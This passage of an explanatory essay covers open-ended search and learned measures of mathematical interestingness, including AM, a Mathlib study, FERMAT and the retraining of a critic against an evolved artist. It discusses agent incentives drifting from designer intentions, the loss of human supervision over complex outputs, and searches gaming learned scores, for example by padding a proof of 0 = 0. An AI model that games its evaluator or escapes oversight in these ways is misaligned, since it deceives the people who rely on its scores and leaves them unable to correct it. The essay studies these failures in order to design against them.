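- The explicit incentives are what the program actually selects for.
- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue, if they can learn and act for themselves.

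The explicit incentive in a directed search is usually a direct version of the ideal objective. For example, someone who wants an accurate image classifier selects for accuracy. In an open-ended search, the incentive is more like a guess about what conditions will eventually lead to something good. A researcher who wants intelligence might build a world that rewards only survival and reproduction, hoping that intelligence will evolve because it helps with both. The incentive is then much less directly connected to the aim, and a small change to the world's rules may have effects that nobody can foresee.

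Agents' own incentives can also differ from the explicit ones. Biological evolution selected people for reproduction, but people want food, sex and company, which used to lead to reproduction more reliably than they do now. For example, people can use contraception or eat so much that they become ill.

Ecoffet and colleagues see this second gap as partly a benefit. Much of what people value, such as art, justice and intellectual curiosity, would disappear if everyone cared only about having as many descendants as possible. Safety research usually tries to make an agent's incentives match its designer's intentions, whereas an open-ended search may produce its best results when agents outgrow the incentives that shaped them. The researchers compare this tension to the choice between a society where scientists study and share whatever they like and one where a central agency controls their work.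 The first society will probably discover more, including more effective weapons.

The argument relies on analogies with evolution and science, and the paper contains no experiment comparing how well people can control the two kinds of search. Ecoffet and colleagues leave open the possibility that open-ended systems have predictable large-scale patterns. Researchers could test this by repeating a simulation many times from slightly different starting points and seeing how often it reaches similar results.

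In 2024, Hughes and colleagues connected the problem of control to their definition of open-endedness. If a system's products become too complex for people to understand, people can no longer supervise it properly. The system also stops being learnable, and therefore open-ended, for human observers. On this view, building an open-ended system includes helping people understand its results.

Understanding an open-ended search would still not be enough to steer it, because there may be no clear objective to adjust and the results are unpredictable by design. In a field as broad as mathematics or protein design, the search could end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins. Hughes and colleagues suggest having people help guide the search, and say that a complete solution would also have to alert them to unexpected and potentially important results.

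## Fitting a score to human choices

A program can learn a score from choices people have already made, which lets them guide a search without looking at every candidate. Mathematics is a good place to try this because mathematicians leave written records of the results they single out. They name some theorems, put some on lists and state some in the introductions to their papers, while most results get no such attention. A program can look for measurable features that the chosen results share and use them to score new results.

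### AM's hand-written rules

The earliest well-known attempt used hand-written rules. *AM* (Lenat, 1976) describes a program that started with 115 simple concepts about sets, such as union and equality, and tried to develop interesting mathematics from them. Some of its about 250 heuristics proposed new concepts, and others estimated how interesting a concept was. The program kept a list of possible tasks, gave each one a priority based on the reasons for doing it, and always did the highest-priority task. Lenat compares this to hill climbing, with interestingness as the height of the landscape.

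One of AM's rules was to study the inputs that give a function its most extreme values, if those values can be ordered. For the function that lists a number's divisors, with the lists ordered by length, this rule leads to numbers with very few divisors, which are the primes. AM also arrived at multiplication in four different ways and rediscovered Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. On its own it found no mathematics that was new to the world, and its performance got worse the further it moved from its starting concepts. Lenat's explanation was that heuristics are often "merely compiled hindsight", so rules that suit familiar concepts may not help much with new ones.

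Lenat suggested collecting heuristics by working backwards from known discoveries, which makes it less surprising that AM found known mathematics. Critics soon asked how much of the success belonged to the program. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, used the program as an example of impressive work whose techniques remain somewhat obscure. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987), who had partly rebuilt AM, examined how it reached numbers. One operation replaced every element of a list with the symbol T, so any list of three things became T, T, T. Lenat named these lists "Numbers". Haase argues that AM had produced only tokens, and that Lenat connected them with the idea of number. The operation also couldn't work on its own output, so AM used it only once.

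AM went on to define arithmetic on these lists, so the name can't explain everything. But it is hard to separate the interestingness the rules detected from the interestingness Lenat saw in the output. Learning from choices other people made for their own purposes avoids part of this problem.

### Choices recorded in Mathlib

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, fitted scores to choices in Mathlib, a collaboratively written library of mathematics in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The study covers 237,115 theorems and three ways of singling them out:

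- Marked theorems appear among the main results in the documentation of their own file. There are 3,205 of them.
- Listed theorems appear on one of four lists, which include a well-known list of 100 theorems and the topics of an undergraduate curriculum.
- Named theorems have a description that calls them by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem. There are 1,684.

Gangloff described each theorem by 15 features that a program can compute as soon as someone has proved it. They include the length of the statement, the number of hypotheses, the ratio of proof length to statement length, and the height of the chain of earlier results beneath the theorem. Another feature measures how evenly the proof draws on different subfields. The score is a weighted sum,

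*I*(*x*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>φ<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + … + *w*<sub>15</sub>φ<sub>15</sub>(*x*),

where φ<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*) is the theorem's percentile on feature *k* among theorems in the same subfield. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the weights that best separate the chosen theorems from the rest. Gangloff fitted the weights on four-fifths of the files and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every file had served as a test.

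The measure of success is AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a random chosen theorem above a random unchosen one. For example, if two chosen theorems score 9 and 5 and three unchosen ones score 7, 4 and 2, the chosen theorem scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Score | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
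| Ratio of proof length to statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Height of the chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use in other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Full profile of 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Full profile and language model together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

No single feature predicted human choices as well as the full profile. The ratio of proof length to statement length, which some systems have used alone, is an imperfect measure of interestingness because a routine computation can have a short statement and a long proof, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines. A high ratio still raises the fitted score, as do explicit hypotheses and a proof that rests on a long chain of results from several subfields.

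For theorems, adding information about later use changed the profile's AUROC by at most 0.003, so a program could score a new theorem without waiting to see how it is used. For definitions, the features available at the start reached an AUROC of only 0.609, compared with 0.677 for later use, probably because people value a definition for the theorems it makes possible.

The language model, Qwen2.5-32B, rated from 0 to 9 how significant mathematicians would consider each theorem, with the theorem's name hidden. When it was also given the proof, it roughly tied with the profile on marked and named theorems and did better on listed ones. Gangloff attributes this lead to the model having learned which results people teach and survey. The model dates from 2024, so current models may well do better.

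Even with an AUROC of 0.813, the score can be a weak guide for picking individual theorems, because only 1.4% of them are marked. If the scores of marked and unmarked theorems follow bell curves of equal width, the highest-scoring tenth contains nearly half the marked theorems, but only about 6% or 7% of the theorems in that tenth are marked.

Some of these choices were decades old, so a score might only reflect established reputations. To test this, Gangloff fitted the profile to the lists as they stood at four dates in 2024 and 2025. The profile then reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.85 in ranking the theorems that curators added later. It did much worse on about 20,000 ordinary research papers, where the task was to predict which results the authors had stated in their introductions. Features of the statement reached an AUROC of 0.529, those of the proof 0.626 and the language model 0.669.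 In such papers, most links between a proof and earlier results are implicit, so several of the best features are missing.

### How far people agree

Gangloff also fitted one shared set of weights to all three kinds of choice and measured how much of each kind's signal it kept. For marked theorems, the shared weights reached 0.758 and the separate weights 0.783. The share is the part above chance,

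(0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) = 0.91.

For named and listed theorems it is 98% and 99%. Gangloff concludes that interestingness is largely shared.

The 91% figure compares two versions of the same formula, so it ignores any preference that the 15 features don't capture and doesn't show that people agree about 91% of theorems. Only about 230 theorems are both marked and named. That is 14% of the named ones, ten times what chance would produce. The small overlap is only weak evidence of disagreement, because the documentation of an obscure file has to mark something, while a list of 100 theorems can include only landmarks.

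The shared weights also had an advantage because they were fitted partly to the same choices they were then used to predict. A stricter test uses weights fitted to one kind of choice to predict another. Gangloff's figures imply that weights tested this way keep between 73% and 95% of the signal.

All three records are collective, and many of the same people may have contributed to more than one. To look for individual taste, Gangloff split the papers of each of 497 prolific authors into two halves and estimated from each half how the author's weights differed from everyone else's. The two estimates correlated at 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.01 when the halves came from different authors. Personal taste is therefore real, but adding it improved the AUROC by only 0.008. Part of this measured taste may reflect presentation, since authors choose what to state first for many reasons. Similarly,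 a curriculum may include a theorem because it is easy to prove in class.

### Ratings of mathematical problems

Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, asked 63 online participants with college mathematics experience to rate how interesting they found math problems. Each participant rated ten problems from 0 to 100, after thinking about each one for at least a minute. Of the 18 problems in the set, 16 came from school competitions or were altered versions of competition problems. The other two were controls, including "What is 28 + 13?"

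When the researchers split the participants into two groups, the groups' average ratings had a squared correlation (*R*²) of 0.72, meaning that one group's averages accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's. The ratings of 12 language models had an *R*² of about 0.48 to 0.78 with the human averages, so the best models predicted those averages about as well as one group of people predicted the other.

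But averages hide a lot of disagreement. With two groups of participants, each average for a typical problem comes from about 16 people. By the standard formula for the reliability of averages, an *R*² of 0.72 implies a correlation of only about 0.26 between two individuals. The controls probably raised the agreement, since almost nobody finds 28 + 13 interesting. A score can therefore closely match a group's average and still poorly predict what any one person likes.

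Mishra and colleagues also compared the spread of the ratings. They measured how many points, on average, one set of ratings would have to move to reproduce the other. Two groups of people differed by 9.5 points. Single models differed from people by 12.4 to 21.9 points, and a pool of four models differed by 9.1. The pool's figure stayed about the same when the researchers chose the pool using some of the problems and tested it on others.

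The models' ratings of interest also closely tracked their ratings of difficulty. Individual people's ratings of interest and difficulty had an average *R*² of 0.47, compared with about 0.9 for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A search that maximised such a model's rating of interest would mostly select for harder problems.

In another experiment, three models wrote 90 problems, and the researchers removed the invalid ones. New participants rated some of the rest without knowing that a machine had written them. Each model's problems averaged between 59 and 63 points, so people found many of them reasonably interesting. But the models predicted these ratings much less accurately than before. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.336 with the ratings, or an *R*² of 0.11, which could be due to chance. Models that had matched people well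 on the competition problems did no better than the others on these.

Part of this drop was to be expected, because these problems were more alike in quality and included none as dull as 28 + 13. The sample also had only a couple of dozen problems. Still, agreement had already fallen on problems that the models wrote without any search that selected for high ratings.

### Interestingness measures that evolve

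Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) evolve the score itself in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*. Their program, FERMAT, starts with a few definitions and builds new ones using fixed rules, such as fixing a variable's value or asking whether a suitable number exists. It also forms conjectures and passes them to an automatic prover. The score is a short Python function that rates how interesting each concept is, and the exploration favours those rated highly.

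A language model, GPT-4o mini, writes new versions of the best functions so far. A function's fitness is the average number of known concepts and theorems that the exploration rediscovers in a minute under its guidance. For number theory, the known items are 180 entries from an introductory textbook. In a version called EvoAbstract, the language model also extracts useful code from successful functions so that later ones can reuse it. The table shows the average number of items rediscovered.

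| Measure that guides the exploration | Start: zero, successor, equality | Start: basic arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Novelty | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| Comprehensibility (few construction steps) | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| Equal mix of five hand-written measures | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Evolved, without reusable code | 10.2 | 22.4 |
| Evolved, with reusable code | 9.6 | 24.0 |

Starting from basic arithmetic, searches using the evolved measures found more than twice as many items as searches using the best hand-written one. It is unclear whether the reusable code made a difference, because the result of 24.0 comes from four runs with a standard deviation of 10.5.

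The system does its own exploration in this method, but the textbook's writers chose the 180 targets, so human choices determine the fitness. Gangloff nevertheless describes the method as learning from the system's own exploration, independently of what humans select. Its advantage over the Mathlib study is that it tests each measure by what happens when a search follows it. If a measure leads the search into useless concepts, the search will usually find few textbook items, and the measure will get a low fitness.

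The fitness function doesn't reward anything interesting that isn't in the textbook, and it penalises useless statements only through the time they take up. The best measures overrated equality, which helps early in a run, and the exploration then produced many redundant or vacuous statements.

### From predicting choices to searching

The Mathlib profile has never guided a search. It was fitted to rank theorems that people had already thought worth writing down, and contributors have no reason to pad a proof to raise a theorem's score. A search that maximised the profile would reward padding. For example, it could state that 0 = 0 and "prove" this by first deriving a deep theorem in number theory and another in topology, then using neither. The statement would be short, and the proof would be long, rest on a long chain of earlier results and draw on several subfields. Using percentiles limits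 the gain from padding, because a theorem already in the top 1% for proof length gains almost nothing from a longer proof, but a search can still push several features to the top at once.

The nearest evidence comes from a test of picking out each of 1,467 chosen theorems from its close variants, using weights fitted to other theorems and their variants. A language model wrote the variants, which were special cases, weaker versions, generalisations and trivial changes, and Gangloff kept those that an automatic prover could prove.

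The profile ranked the original first in 55% of the groups, compared with 21% for guessing. Most of the gain over guessing came from features that measure how well a statement follows from the preceding text in its file. The human author had written that text to lead up to the original theorem. Without those features, the figure fell to 33%.

Even the remaining advantage didn't carry over to new kinds of variant. Gangloff left one kind out of the fitting, removed the features that count a theorem's arguments, and compared the original with variants of the missing kind. The profile ranked the original above 55% of weaker versions, 56% of generalisations and only 16% of special cases, where guessing would give 50%. It apparently reflected how the language model builds variants rather than what makes the original better. This is a serious weakness for an evolutionary search, because mutation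 constantly produces close variants.

### Retraining a critic against the artist

If a search finds the errors in a learned score, one response is to show the score its mistakes and train it again. In 2018, Soderlund and Blair, in *Adversarial Image Generation using Evolution and Deep Learning*, did this with pictures. An evolved program, the artist, computes a colour or shade for each pair of coordinates. A neural network, the critic, learns to give real images a value near 0 and evolved images a value near 1. Each round has three steps:

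1. The critic trains on real images and on images from earlier rounds.
2. The artist evolves until the critic gives one of its images a value below 0.01.
3. That image joins the critic's training set as another fake.

A trick that fools the critic in one round should therefore stop working in the next. Soderlund and Blair tested how much the critic's memory matters in 40 runs of 500 rounds each, with four versions of the training and handwritten digits as the real images. They then had the final critics judge images from other runs. The table covers the two versions in which the critic started from scratch in every round and gives the average value for the last 200 images of each run.

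| Final critics trained on | Images from runs with a ten-image memory | Images from runs with a full memory |
|---|---|---|
| The ten latest images | 45% | 2% |
| All earlier images | 99% | 62% |

Critics with a full memory rejected almost everything that had fooled the forgetful ones, while images evolved against a full memory easily fooled the forgetful critics. A memory of old failures clearly makes a critic harder to exploit. But the images behind the 62% figure had scored below 1% with the critic they evolved against, and they fared much worse with critics trained the same way in other runs. Part of the gap arises because the final critics had trained on more rounds, but some of it probably reflects tricks that work on only one critic. A researcher could therefore keep a few critics out of the search and use them to check its results.

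Many of the evolved images looked like digits, unlike those that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved against a fixed classifier. Soderlund and Blair think this may be because their method favours short programs, so retraining may not fully explain the result. With colour photographs, a typical run first produced about 20 plain images and 30 that resembled flags, then more complex patterns, some of which suggested landscapes or a wine glass. No outside viewers rated the images, and the researchers chose which to show.

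The method needs no human time during a run. A colour image took about two minutes on a desktop computer, though sometimes up to an hour. But the critic learns to recognise real images, not interesting ones, and it treats every evolved image as a failure, even one that people would love. A person could instead label each round's image as interesting or dull. At five seconds each, 500 labels would take about 42 minutes. This would fit the score to human choices about the images the search produces, but Soderlund and Blair did not test it.

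### Returning to human selection

A program can also hand selection back to a person at intervals. Suppose a run has 500 generations of 100 images, and a person chooses parents from a screen of 15 images after every 20 generations. At five seconds per image, the person would need 31 minutes to view all 25 screens, compared with 69 hours to view every image in the run. Each time the person picks one image over the other 14, the program also gets 14 comparisons for refitting its score, or 350 over the run.

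The person can correct the search only if the screen shows at least one image worth choosing. After 20 generations of automatic selection, all 15 images may be versions of the same dull, high-scoring image. Including some low-scoring images and some from earlier in the run would reduce this risk.

The evidence for this approach is mostly anecdotal. Lenat reports that he developed one of AM's suggestions, to study numbers with unusually many divisors, into a little new mathematics, which fills an appendix of his thesis. In the other example, an experiment by Banarse and colleagues, an artist evolved 3D forms alongside Gemini. Neither project compared a run with human choices to an equally long automatic one. Researchers therefore don't know how often a person needs to intervene, or whether one person's choices would lead to results that others find interesting.

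### Combining unlike scores

When two scores have different errors, a candidate that one score overrates may still do badly on the other. If each score is the sum of quality and independent noise with equal variance, each has a correlation of 0.71 with quality, and their average has a correlation of 0.82. Averaging doesn't improve the correlation if both scores have the same errors.

The Mathlib results fit this pattern, since the profile and the language model together did better than either alone on all three kinds of choice. Gangloff also tried a second language model from another company, but its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.895 with those of the first, so combining the two models would probably add much less. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, the best pool consisted mainly of models from one family, plus one from another company. Adding more models tended to worsen the match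 with people.

Adding more measures to a score doesn't always improve it. In FERMAT, an equally weighted mix of five measures did worse than comprehensibility alone from every starting point, because the weaker measures diluted the best one. Finding good weights requires examples of human choices. Mathlib's contributors had already supplied thousands of examples for their own purposes, but for a new kind of image someone would have to collect them.

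How the program combines the scores also matters. The padded proof of 0 = 0 might reach the 99th percentile on the profile, while a language model reading the statement would probably put it near the bottom. Averaging the two percentiles would place it around the middle, but taking the lower one would eliminate it. The drawback of taking the lower one is that a good theorem then has to rank high on both scores.

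None of these comparisons ran a search that could exploit the combined score. In the closest test, Nguyen and colleagues found that evolved images could still fool three classifiers at once. The three networks did the same task, so the result is weaker evidence about combining scores as different as a measure of a proof's structure and a language model's rating.

### Stopping early

Limiting selection pressure helps when a score is reliable over only part of its range. Soderlund and Blair's program limits it in each round by accepting the first image that scores below 0.01 instead of searching for the lowest possible score. They say this threshold gave a good balance between artist and critic, but they report no comparison with other values. When they stopped evolution after 200,000 evaluations without reaching the threshold, the image was sometimes just a pattern of diagonal stripes.

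AM did worse as it moved away from its starting concepts, which also suggests that shorter runs can be better. But AM needed a fairly long chain of steps to get from sets to numbers and then to primes, so stopping too soon would have lost its best results.

A learned score can instead serve as a rough filter, like the complexity scores for images, with a person making the final choice. In the bell-curve estimate for Mathlib, someone who read only the top-scoring tenth of theorems would find nearly half of the marked ones. That tenth still contains about 23,700 theorems, which would take 33 hours to read at five seconds each, and few people can judge a theorem that quickly.

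Using evidence to choose a stopping point also takes human time. A researcher could sample 20 candidates from each of ten levels of the score and have ten people rate each one, which would take about 2.8 hours in total at five seconds per rating. The ratings would show where a higher score stops meaning a more interesting result, at least for candidates like those in the sample. A longer run or a different substrate would need a new sample.
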